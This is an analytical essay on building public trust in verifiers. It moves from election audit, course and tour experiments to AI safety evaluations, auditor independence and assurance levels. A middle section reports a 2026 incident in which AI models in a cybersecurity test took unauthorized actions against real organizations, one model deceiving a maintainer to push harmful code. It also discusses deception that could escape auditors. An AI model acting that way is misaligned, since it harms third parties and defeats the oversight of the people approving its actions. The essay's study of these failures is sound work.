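The existence of an audit alone did not raise confidence on any of the three questions. Reporting an error of either size added about 6 points out of 100 to confidence that the right candidate had won, but had no clear effect on the other two answers. The gain is fragile, because the gain from the 1% error is no longer statistically reliable when people who failed attention checks are included. Still, admitting to an error did no harm here, and the precise figure may have made the audit seem more like a real check.

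Another explanation is that many voters already expect large errors. Most Republicans in the sample believed that officials miscount more than 5% of ballots, and only 13% held the realistic view that the share is below 1%. For someone who expects one ballot in twenty to be miscounted, a published error of 0.02% is good news. Officials who hide small errors to protect confidence may be withholding a figure that would reassure the most suspicious voters.

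Larger errors did reduce confidence. In a separate question, a candidate had won by 1,000 votes and an audit had changed the count by 10, 100 or 500 votes. Compared with a 10-vote change, confidence was about 5 points lower for a 100-vote change and about 15 points lower for a 500-vote change. A 500-vote change need not alter the winner, but people can reasonably doubt a system whose count was off by half the winning margin.

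The conjoint experiment tested how the way an audit is conducted affects confidence in election results. Each respondent saw three pairs of invented counties and chose the county in each pair whose results inspired more confidence. Six features varied at random: the share of ballots checked, the number of errors, who did the audit, who could see the results, the winner's party and the office at stake. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a county's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could easily explain.

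| Feature | Compared with | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly | Results not shared | +21.9 | +22.6 | +24.1 |
| Results given to the media | Results not shared | +17.7 | +17.3 | +19.4 |
| 10% of ballots checked | 1% checked | +15.0 | +18.4 | +12.2 |
| 5% of ballots checked | 1% checked | +8.1 | +11.2 | +5.5 |
| Outside contractor did the audit | Local officials did it | +3.4 | +11.9 | −4.9 |
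| 100 errors found | No errors found | +0.9* | +7.4 | −3.8* |
| Republican won | Democrat won | −1.6* | +15.1 | −13.6 |

Publishing the results had the largest effect, and it was almost the same for both parties. For Republicans, it was larger than even the effect of their own side winning. Part of the effect must come from the comparison with secret results, since few states keep audit results secret and doing so looks suspicious. Giving the results only to journalists produced most of the same gain.

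The number of errors the audit found, between none and 100, had no consistent effect. Republicans leaned towards counties where the audit had found 100, perhaps because finding errors suggests that the auditors were really looking, but with so many comparisons, this result may be due to chance. It hardly mattered whether the race was for president or a school board.

The winner's party divided Republicans and Democrats most, since each side had more confidence in its own party's victories. They also disagreed about outside contractors. Republicans and independents preferred them to election officials, while Democrats trusted them less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to two reviews that Republicans had commissioned, one by Cyber Ninjas in Arizona and a similar one in Wisconsin. An "outside contractor" may therefore have sounded independent to one group and partisan to the other. Describing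 an AI evaluator as "independent" could divide people in the same way once they associate outside evaluators with one side of a political dispute.

None of the respondents read an audit report. Just learning that the results were available influenced their choice. Something similar happened in Scherer's second group, whose members learned that a public database existed and saw its totals. People can gain confidence from knowing that anyone may inspect the evidence, even if they don't inspect it themselves. This confidence is reasonable if capable critics do inspect the evidence, because a verifier that published false results would then risk exposure.

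Choosing between two invented counties is also much easier than changing one's mind about a real election. Georgia published its tallies in 2020, but the dispute continued. The experiment shows which audits people prefer, but it may greatly overstate how much those audits would persuade someone who already believes the other side cheated.

### System cards, incident reports and transcripts

AI developers and evaluators publish evidence in forms that resemble those Scherer tested. A system card mostly gives totals, such as OpenAI's count of serious misbehavior in replayed coding tasks. An incident report describes one event in detail. A transcript records what a model wrote and did during a test. It is the least processed of these forms, and people usually share its most alarming lines.

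Scherer's results suggest that an alarming transcript could affect readers who don't think it shows much, and that a total alone would alarm them less. But most deaths reported to VAERS after a vaccination would have happened anyway, whereas a transcript records something the model really did. Greater concern after reading one can therefore be reasonable, although a single transcript doesn't show how often the model would do the same thing elsewhere, and it may be unclear whether the model believed its actions had real consequences.

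Developers can search their records to show how common an incident is. After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. It serves roughly the same purpose for an incident as the Vaccine Safety Datalink does for a VAERS report, but it is weaker because Anthropic used its own model to look for its own models' misconduct. Anthropic also arranged for METR to investigate independently, which matters most to readers who would not accept the company's count.

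### When the verifier reports its own failure

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test that went wrong. To see how capable AI models were, it gave them a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, disclosed that some of the models had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

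The report also gave totals for the institute's 122 runs of the challenge with seven models, which included 19 unauthorized actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, most of them in one sustained sequence, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unauthorized actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

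AISI also acknowledged that it had routinely allowed internet access and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, so it learned of the problem from general security monitoring. Some tasks were set up incorrectly, so they appeared to the model to have no legitimate solution, but the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident.

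A published failure can raise trust because a verifier that approved everything would not report one. But this failure involved the verifier as well as the model, so the document was evidence of both the institute's honesty and its carelessness. Readers had reason to trust the institute more if they had doubted its honesty, or less if they had assumed it was competent.

Expert reactions divided along these lines. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, who called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought the institute was right to disclose the incident, but said it should have had proper monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter: "You just don't test without monitoring." The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) also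 treated the event mainly as the institute's own accident, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". None of the three suggested that the institute was hiding anything, but it declined Scientific American's interview requests, which limited how far outsiders could question its account.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to how people described the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that talk of an AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind the event. Her objection is fair for the choice to allow internet access and remove the filters, but less convincing for the deception, which nobody had asked for and the institute had not expected.

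Headlines made the event sound broader than it was. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) gave the two companies equal prominence, although one model did most of the hacking. People who read past the headlines often found a more accurate account that included the caveats. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers had deliberately provided internet access and were unsure when the model understood its actions were real. The Record repeated the institute's request for "caution and nuance", but also reported that similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had rattled policymakers.

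Some people doubted the alarm instead. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* linked to an earlier article that raised the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's own disclosure. The suspicion is weaker here than it would be for a company's announcement, because the institute does not sell the models and a stunt would hardly need a public body to admit that it had failed to watch its own test. A determined skeptic could still say that an institute whose purpose is to find dangers benefits from finding a dramatic one.

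In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This makes it less likely that the model attacked because it assumed the other people were fictional, but does not rule it out, since the model may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so their improvement is hard to interpret.

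Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A company has an incentive to describe its product more gently, so this agreement is stronger evidence than a joint statement of reassurance would have been. Both bodies were examining the same incident, however, so their agreement does not provide a second measurement of how often the behavior occurs.

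News coverage again favored the vivid detail. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) introduced the story with a line the model had written to the project's maintainer: "I don’t think your warning is fair". That line is much easier to remember than the replays, which are more informative about the danger.

Press coverage shows how journalists and specialists reacted to the disclosure and is a poor guide to what the public concluded. Polls in September found widespread fear of AI, but by then company leaders had issued their own warnings and Trump had dismissed them, so the polls cannot isolate the effect of one incident. Scherer's design would suit the question well. Researchers could give one group the number of runs and unauthorized actions, give a second group the same numbers plus the transcript, and ask both how dangerous they thought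 the model was and how much they trusted the institute that tested it.

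## Whether explanation and first-hand observation win over doubters

Publishing evidence leaves people to make sense of it on their own. Election officials have also tried explaining to voters how they protect and check the count, and inviting them to watch. Studies of explanation have found conflicting results. A paid course raised Republican doubters' confidence in elections by about 15 points out of 100, but a publicity campaign aimed at similar voters left their general confidence unchanged.

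### A paid course on election integrity

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested how much facts can change the beliefs of people who study them closely. They recruited 871 conservative Republicans online between November 1 and 4, 2024, just before the presidential election, and randomly assigned them to a course on election integrity or a similar course on the three branches of government.

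The election course had about 24 modules on topics like how officials keep track of ballots and whether non-citizens voted in 2020. It rebutted false claims from both parties, including the Republican claim that fake votes cost Trump the 2020 election and the Democratic claim that his campaign worked with Russia to alter the 2016 tallies. Participants could take notes and ask an AI tutor questions. Each module ended with a quiz, and participants had to find the right answers before moving on. Their pay averaged $8.85 and depended partly on how much they learned, but not on whether they changed their minds.

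Compared with the other course, the election course raised general confidence in US elections by 9.6 points out of 100, and by 14.7 points among people who started below the midpoint. Confidence in the 2020 election rose by similar amounts. Participants also expected the 2024 election to be fairer, although the course did not discuss it. People who knew more about politics gained more. This is some evidence against theories of motivated reasoning, under which knowledgeable partisans should be the best at explaining away unwelcome facts.

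Two weeks later, after Trump had won, the gain in general confidence had shrunk to 3.6 points overall and 4.5 among doubters. Part of this drop may be artificial, because the researchers assumed that anyone who skipped the second survey had gone back to their original view, and because Trump's victory probably raised confidence in the comparison group too. But the gain in confidence about 2020 also shrank by about two-thirds, and Republicans nationally barely changed their minds about 2020 after Trump won, so most of the drop was probably real.

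### A publicity campaign in Houston

The political scientist Thad Kousser and colleagues tested whether explanation builds trust in a field experiment published in *Science Advances* and summarized in Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. They used a machine-learning model to identify about 148,000 Houston-area voters who were likely to be conservative and skeptical of how officials run elections. From late September 2024 until the last days before the election, a random half of them received online videos, text messages, television spots, display ads and postcards describing how officials enforce the laws that protect Texas elections. The researchers checked whether each voter turned out and surveyed about 6,400 of them a month after the campaign began.

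The campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence in elections, and it did not lower people's estimates of how often non-citizens vote illegally. It may have slightly raised trust in voting by mail, but one small gain among several measured outcomes can easily be due to chance. The survey took place while the campaign was still running, so the result can't be explained by people forgetting the messages after they stopped. Kousser had worked on several of the more encouraging experiments described below, so he had no obvious reason to want a disappointing result.

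An earlier field experiment also had disappointing results. In 2020, Biggers, Elder and colleagues mailed California voters information about how officials protect and track mail ballots, but turnout did not measurably rise (*Can Addressing Integrity Concerns about Mail Balloting Increase Turnout?*, 2022). This is weaker evidence about trust, because a letter might reassure people without making them more likely to vote.

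### Brief explanations inside surveys

Most other studies show people a short message during a survey and measure trust immediately afterwards. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (Gaudette, Hill and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 8,338 people after the 2022 midterm elections to watch either real videos from election officials or a commercial for cars or insurance. A video of about 30 seconds from officials in the viewer's own state or county raised trust in the state's elections by 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 4, about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In a second experiment with videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County, Arizona, Republicans responded at least as much as Democrats.

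Several of the same researchers then varied the messages in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust* (Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, 2026). They had Stephen Richer, the official who ran Maricopa's vote count, repeat a television interview almost word for word as an advertisement, and the two versions worked equally well. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they tested three posters and two videos, and only the videos had a detectable effect. A video that explained a few safeguards raised trust more than one that quickly listed 48.

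The table converts the results to points out of 100 so that they can be compared with the course.

| What people received | Elections they rated | Immediate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Course of about 24 modules | US elections generally | 10 |
| Video from officials in their own state or county | Their own state | 4 |
| The same video | Other states | 1 |
| Richer's explanation, either version | Maricopa County | 9 |
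| Video on a few safeguards | Contra Costa County, California | 6 |
| Video on 48 safeguards | Contra Costa County, California | 3 |

Richer's explanation took about a minute and seems to have worked almost as well as the whole course. But the viewers came from all over the country and were rating one distant county. Opinions about an unfamiliar place are probably easier to shift than a Republican's settled view of American elections, and the explanation had little or no effect on trust in elections elsewhere.

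Trust usually rose mainly for the place the message described. The videos from Virginia and Maricopa raised viewers' trust in other states' elections about six times as much as their trust in their own state's. Gaudette and colleagues see this as a sign that viewers were responding to the content and not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It also means that a good explanation from one county does little to raise confidence in elections across the country.

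*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of message before the 2022 midterms. One group of Americans read about the election's safeguards, along with a warning that others might try to mislead them. A second group read how Republican judges and officials had rejected Trump's fraud claims, and a third read something unrelated. The share of Republicans who accepted that Biden had rightfully won in 2020 was 32.5% in the third group, 38.5% among those who had read about safeguards, and 43.8% among those who had read what fellow Republicans said.

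By December, the effects of the Republican statements were no longer detectable, while people who had read about safeguards still believed in somewhat less fraud. But nearly a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then, and none of the later effects differed measurably from the first ones. The study is therefore only weak evidence that explaining safeguards has the longer-lasting effect. In a parallel experiment in Brazil, explanation also worked better than statements from allies of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president.

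In a third experiment, the explanation clearly raised confidence only when the researchers left out the warning about being misled. Carey and colleagues conclude that new facts about procedures are what change people's minds. A survey that Gaudette and colleagues cite supports this. Only 15% of voters said they knew that officials verify signatures, but 64% said knowing this would make them more confident.

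Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, tested a message about a different safeguard: Democrats and Republicans oversee elections together, and neither party can change the outcome alone. They recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email just before the 2022 midterms. They call the study a field experiment, but participants saw the message in an online survey, after a quiz question that gave them a chance to win a $20 gift card. The message raised the share who fully trusted election outcomes by about 5 percentage points, and a follow-up survey suggested that the effect lasted a month.

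About 12% of the people assigned to the message quit the survey, compared with less than 1% of the others. If the most distrustful people quit in irritation, those who stayed would look more trusting without anyone having changed their mind. Cao and Athey report that the gain remains after a standard correction for uneven dropout.

Cao and Athey also checked official voting records and found that turnout was 1.4 points lower among people assigned to the message. The difference was concentrated among Republicans, especially those who saw Democrats as less of a threat. Cao and Athey suggest that these voters became more confident of winning and felt less need to vote. The two groups in the turnout comparison were almost the same size, so the uneven dropout doesn't explain the difference, but the overall effect is close to what chance could produce. If it is real, reassuring people about a system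 can also make them less likely to take part in it.

### Why the results differ

Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues warned in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (2023) that researchers knew little about how such messages work in the real world. Outside experts raised the same doubt about Carey's experiments in Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab*. The Houston result suggests they were right to worry, and the other studies give some clues about why.

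Attention is the most likely explanation. In Gaudette's experiments, about nine in ten viewers could recall a detail of the video they had watched, whereas voters in Houston could skip the advertisement and throw away the postcard. If only one in ten people took in a message, and it persuaded 10% of those who did, trust across the whole group would rise by one percentage point. A survey of 6,400 people, split evenly between the two groups, can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 2.5 points. The messages may therefore have worked on the few people who noticed them without changing the opinion of skeptical voters as a group.

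Giving people more explanation doesn't reliably increase the immediate effect. Single videos produced clear gains in surveys, whereas weeks of messages in Houston did not, and the video with 48 safeguards did worse than the shorter list. More explanation might make the effect last longer, but the evidence is mixed. *Counter-framing and persistence of election messaging on trust in American elections*, by Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues, found that the effect of one official video had disappeared a week later. In an experiment with 4,293 voters, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) found that brief AI-written messages still had an effect after a week. The effect of Cao and Athey's short message seems to have lasted longer than either.

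Payment probably matters mainly because it holds people's attention. Stagnaro's participants earned money for learning, but people in the video experiments responded without any reward for correct answers. They were still paid to take the survey, which gave them a reason to watch a dull video to the end, and no public campaign can pay every voter to do that.

People who volunteer are also unusual. Before assigning anyone to a course, Stagnaro and colleagues excluded 263 people, some of whom did not want to take part in a long study. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two courses fair, but it can't show how people who refused would have reacted. The researchers acknowledge that their participants may have been more open to new information than the average Republican. Still, doubters who agreed to listen changed their views at least as much as other people, both in the course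 and in Carey's American experiment, so doubt alone does not seem to prevent explanation from persuading people.

Competing messages don't explain why the Houston campaign didn't raise confidence even briefly. Stagnaro's course worked in the last four days of a bitter campaign. In Boudreau and colleagues' study, trust rose even among people who saw a video of Trump alleging fraud after the official one. But both studies gave the official explanation either a lot of time or as much time as the accusations. In ordinary life, a skeptical voter may hear dozens of accusations for every explanation, and the explanation has to compete with everything else on the screen.

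Politeness may also exaggerate some of the gains in surveys, since someone who has just learned that fraud is rare can guess what answer the researchers hope for. Stagnaro and colleagues reply that both courses rewarded learning in the same way, so any pressure to please should have been equal. This is only partly convincing, because a course on the branches of government doesn't suggest an answer to a question about voter fraud. The gain that remained two weeks later is harder to explain as politeness.

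None of the studies isolated the effect of attention. Researchers could do so by paying a random half of a group of skeptical voters to watch the campaign's own videos and leaving the rest to come across them at home. If only the paid viewers changed their minds, the problem would be getting doubters to listen. If neither group did, the encouraging surveys would look much less relevant to real skeptics.

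### Visiting the place where officials count votes

Maricopa County, the center of the partisan review in 2021, also offered the public tours of its election facility. Visitors spent up to two hours looking at the ballot vault and the counting machines, some opened to show the wiring. They could try verifying signatures and ask officials any question. Prather and Kousser, in *Can election facility tours increase trust in elections?*, surveyed about 200 visitors at the start and end of their tour. The table shows average trust out of 4.

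| Elections in | All visitors | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | 3.57 before, 3.82 after | 3.09 before, 3.53 after | 3.95 before, 4.00 after |
| Arizona | 3.46 before, 3.67 after | 3.05 before, 3.38 after | 3.76 before, 3.86 after |
| United States | 3.22 before, 3.37 after | 2.64 before, 2.98 after | 3.67 before, 3.70 after |

Among Republicans, the gain in trust for Maricopa was about as large as the gain from Stagnaro's course among doubters. Trust also rose for elections across the state and the country, which mostly did not happen with the videos. Visitors may have realized that other places use similar safeguards, or talking to some election officials may have improved their opinion of officials in general.

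But the visitors had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Even the Republicans started above the middle of the scale, so few of them can have been hardened skeptics. The visitors answered the second survey at the end of the visit, after the staff had been generous with their time, and goodwill towards the staff could have raised every answer. Nobody yet knows how long the gains last.

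Richer, whose office ran the tours, later published figures for 329 visitors in *Can Election Facility Tours Improve Voter Confidence?* Average trust rose from 3.63 to 3.86, and from 3.14 to 3.58 among Republicans. The survey was optional, and more than 1,000 people toured the facility in 2024, so most visitors are missing from the results. Even 1,000 visitors is only about one for every 2,000 ballots the county counted in 2020. A county with more applicants than places could measure the effect of the tour itself by choosing visitors by lottery and surveying everyone who had applied.

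### Audit summaries and dashboards

Officials can show their checks to far more people online. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 Americans saw either an illustrated summary of a real election audit or an unrelated graphic about recycling. Those shown a summary were randomly assigned a version covering the audit's process, its results or both. Every version raised confidence in the jurisdiction that held the audit, but none raised confidence in elections elsewhere. The version that explained the process in simple steps worked best, and the results version worked least well. This fits the finding by Jaffe and colleagues that voters care more about how officials conduct an audit than about what it finds.

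These summary graphics worked although the Bay Area posters had failed. They described a specific check using real data, which may have persuaded people more than general statements about security. The experiment was also about four times as large, so it could detect smaller effects, and its questions concerned an example jurisdiction instead of the respondents' own region. The Elections Group offers officials templates for such summaries, so it has an interest in their success.

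Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, tested a Florida website that lets voters explore audit results and look at images of actual ballots. Of the 2,439 voters in the experiment, some saw the website for Leon County, some saw an ordinary audit report from their own county, and a comparison group saw neither. The researchers conclude that viewing an audit can raise confidence and that interactive formats show promise. However, they built the website themselves, and the experiment showed people evidence that most voters would never look for.

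### Learning that someone else was watching

Most people will never visit a counting center, but they can hear from observers who did. In *Can citizen election observation increase public confidence in US elections?*, Barker, Samet and Hyde (2026) ran several survey experiments on nonpartisan citizen observers, who are common abroad but little known in the United States. In some experiments, people imagined an election that their preferred candidate had lost. Another described a real Carter Center mission in Fulton County, Georgia, in 2022, two years after the disputed presidential count there.

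People, including Republicans, were more confident in the election when they learned that observers had approved it. In the imaginary election, they were also more likely to accept that the declared winner had won. Barker and colleagues found that the news mainly helped people who were uncertain and did little to persuade the most hardened skeptics. Their summary does not indicate that approval of one county changed opinions about the rest of the country.

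Observers from rival parties might be more persuasive, since each side would expect its own observers to object to cheating. Cao and Athey's study is the closest test, but its participants were told about shared oversight in general, not what any observer had seen. Neither study tested a verdict that Republican and Democratic observers reached together after watching the same count. Arizona's review shows only what happened when one party ran the check and the other side rejected it.

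### Explaining an AI evaluation

None of these experiments explained an AI evaluation to people who doubted it. The closest is the survey experiment on AI audits described earlier, but it can't show whether a skeptic who understood a real test would believe the result.

The election studies suggest that an evaluator would probably do better to describe a few important steps than to list every precaution, as many system cards do. It should also tell people in advance about anything that will look bad. UC San Diego's *How to Build Trust in Elections* reports that Americans trusted a result less after learning that the count had taken several days, but that a message explaining beforehand why counts take time prevented this drop in trust. Before publishing an alarming failure rate, an AI evaluator could similarly explain that it had designed the test to provoke failures.

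Gains in trust might not spread from one AI evaluation to another, just as they rarely spread from one county to the next. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because a company may replace its model within months. It would also be partly reasonable for doubters to limit their trust this way, because a careful test of one model is weak evidence that a different company tested its own model properly.

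Election officials, unlike AI evaluators, can answer a specific fear with a simple fact. *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* (Grossmann, 2026) gives the example that voting machines have no connection to the internet. An honest course on AI evaluations would have to tell doubters that models often recognize when they are being tested and that nobody knows how many dangers testers miss. Some people might trust the evaluator more for admitting this, but many could reasonably finish with less confidence in the verdict. Researchers should therefore measure both whether students' trust goes up and whether they get better at telling a strong evaluation from a weak one.

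Watching AI safety tests would help less than watching an election does. A visitor to Maricopa can see a paper ballot, read the vote and follow it to the machine. Visitors to an AI laboratory would see people at computers while software ran thousands of tests, and most would have to trust the staff's explanation of the results. Evaluators also can't show the public some of the most important tests, such as those on biological weapons, without revealing dangerous information.

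AI tutors could give many more people the kind of patient explanation that Stagnaro's participants received, and in the experiment with election messages, those written by AI were as effective as versions that humans had reviewed. But people who distrust AI companies would have good reason to be wary of a chatbot made by one of those companies explaining why its safety tests were reliable.

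## Designing AI evaluations that outsiders can credit

A clear explanation of a safety test does little to persuade people who think the evaluator would have passed the system anyway. They need a reason to believe that the evaluator would have reported bad news. Several proposals for AI evaluation could give them one, though most supporters of these proposals aim to improve the tests and have little evidence about public trust.

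### The same tests under two arrangements

Suppose two bodies run identical tests on the same model, and a skeptic initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is safe. The developer chose and pays the first body and can veto its report. A public office assigned the second, which publishes whatever it finds. The skeptic thinks that if the model were dangerous, the first body would report the danger 20% of the time and the second 60%.

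By the earlier formula, a pass from the first body multiplies the odds of safety by 1.25, and a pass from the second multiplies them by 2.5. The doubter's belief in safety rises to about 35% after the first and just over 50% after the second, although the tests were the same. To reach 75%, the doubter would have to put the chance of hearing bad news at about 86%.

The doubter also expects the first body to fail the model 14% of the time and the second to fail it 42% of the time. To get the more persuasive pass, a developer must therefore accept what looks to the doubter like a much greater risk of failure. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured how much each feature of an AI evaluation changes a doubter's estimate.

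### What auditors could find at each assurance level

Evaluators can report only what they are able to find. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much evaluators could find with increasing access.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks; requests to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, safety filters switched off, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
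| AAL-2 | Months; also samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; also the model's internal workings, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion |
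| AAL-4 | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware compromised before delivery |

At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. People who suspect carelessness could learn a lot from an AAL-2 audit, because the auditors repeat some of the company's tests and can catch it publishing only the flattering results. The audit would be much less informative to people who suspect a cover-up, since even an honest auditor could miss one.

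AAL-3 would address that suspicion, but auditors can't yet reliably account for all of a company's computing power, so they can't rule out a hidden training run. They would also need automatic monitoring that detects when a model has changed, and agreement on which changes are large enough to cancel an earlier verdict. AAL-4 adds software tools with mathematically proven security and checks on the chips. One system that protects both the auditor's tests and the developer's model has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

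In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They guessed that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. Those sums are small for a leading AI company, so the main obstacles are technical problems and companies' reluctance to open their systems.

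Some companies will refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds records. Outsiders could see an auditor do this without understanding any of the tests.

### Selection, payment and the right to publish

Several groups have proposed rules on how developers pay evaluators. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, forbids pay that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

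Such a rule does not address an evaluator's hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. They also advise audit firms not to rely heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but a specialist AI auditor might struggle to stay below that cap because there are so few frontier developers.

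Developers are still choosing their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, under a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. In an experiment in Gujarat, audit reports became more honest when the audited companies neither chose nor paid their auditors, but the experiment did not measure public trust.

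Outsiders can't give an evaluator credit for independence they don't know about. Staufer and colleagues checked whether 20 evaluation reports explained how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 17 gave no information, including every sampled report from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The sample ends in early 2025, and some evaluators have since become more open about their funding. Evaluators could provide the missing information in a sentence or two in each report.

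Giving evaluators a right to publish would address the doubter's suspicion most directly. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full one. OpenAI has taken a first step by publishing excerpts from its agreements for testing before release. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which experts called for legal "safe harbors" to protect evaluators who work without a contract, and the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face.

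Anthropic's draft would require evaluators who find an imminent risk of the kinds it lists to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. That would stop a company from hiding the worst findings, but the public might not hear of them. Of the proposed features, publication has the best evidence of an effect on trust, though that evidence comes from Jaffe and colleagues' study of choices between invented counties.

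### Fixed criteria, critics and accreditation

A verifier that decides what counts as a failure after seeing the results can always find a reason to pass the system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria written in advance, and each certificate to state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They acknowledge that no widely accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough yet.

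OpenAI partly adopted the approach of setting criteria in advance when it defined its "Critical" level of hacking ability before releasing Astra. Under the White House accord, companies have until January 31, 2027 to write and adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. That is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before the standards exist. Advance criteria should make tests harder to manipulate, but whether they also increase public trust is unknown.

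Including critics in the evaluation team is the least developed idea. Brundage and colleagues would let audit teams draw on experts from research institutions and civil society, but more for their skills than for their skepticism. A stronger version would let a prominent critic choose some of the tests, watch them and publish a dissent. No one in AI seems to have formally adopted this version.

Research on elections gives the idea some support. Cao and Athey found that hearing about oversight by both parties raised confidence. Under the probability model, a critic who had every reason to report a danger but found none would also be persuasive. But Arizona's review showed that a critic's sponsors can ignore the main finding and publicize the remaining suspicions. An AI evaluator could reduce that risk by having critics write down, before the tests, which results would change their minds.

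Accreditation has more backing. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that no clear framework showed which evaluators were trustworthy and in what areas. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, published by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that AI companies helped to found, recommends a skills framework, regular competence checks, a public register of evaluators, and routes for complaints and whistleblowers. It also recommends that professional bodies publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest an AI counterpart to the PCAOB that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's credentials.

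California's new designation for evaluators is an early form of accreditation. A register can keep out incompetent evaluators, but skeptics have little reason to be reassured by it if nobody is ever removed. Publishing disciplinary outcomes would therefore probably matter more for trust than the entry requirements, although this is an inference from the model. The high deficiency rates reported by the PCAOB show that an overseer can publish bad news about auditors, but they do not show that investors trust audits more as a result.

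### Government evaluators and the law in December 2026

Some proposals would further reduce developers' control over evaluation by stationing government evaluators inside the companies. The best-developed version is the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none is law. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a separate plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

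| Proposal | Who would do the checking | Power to stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
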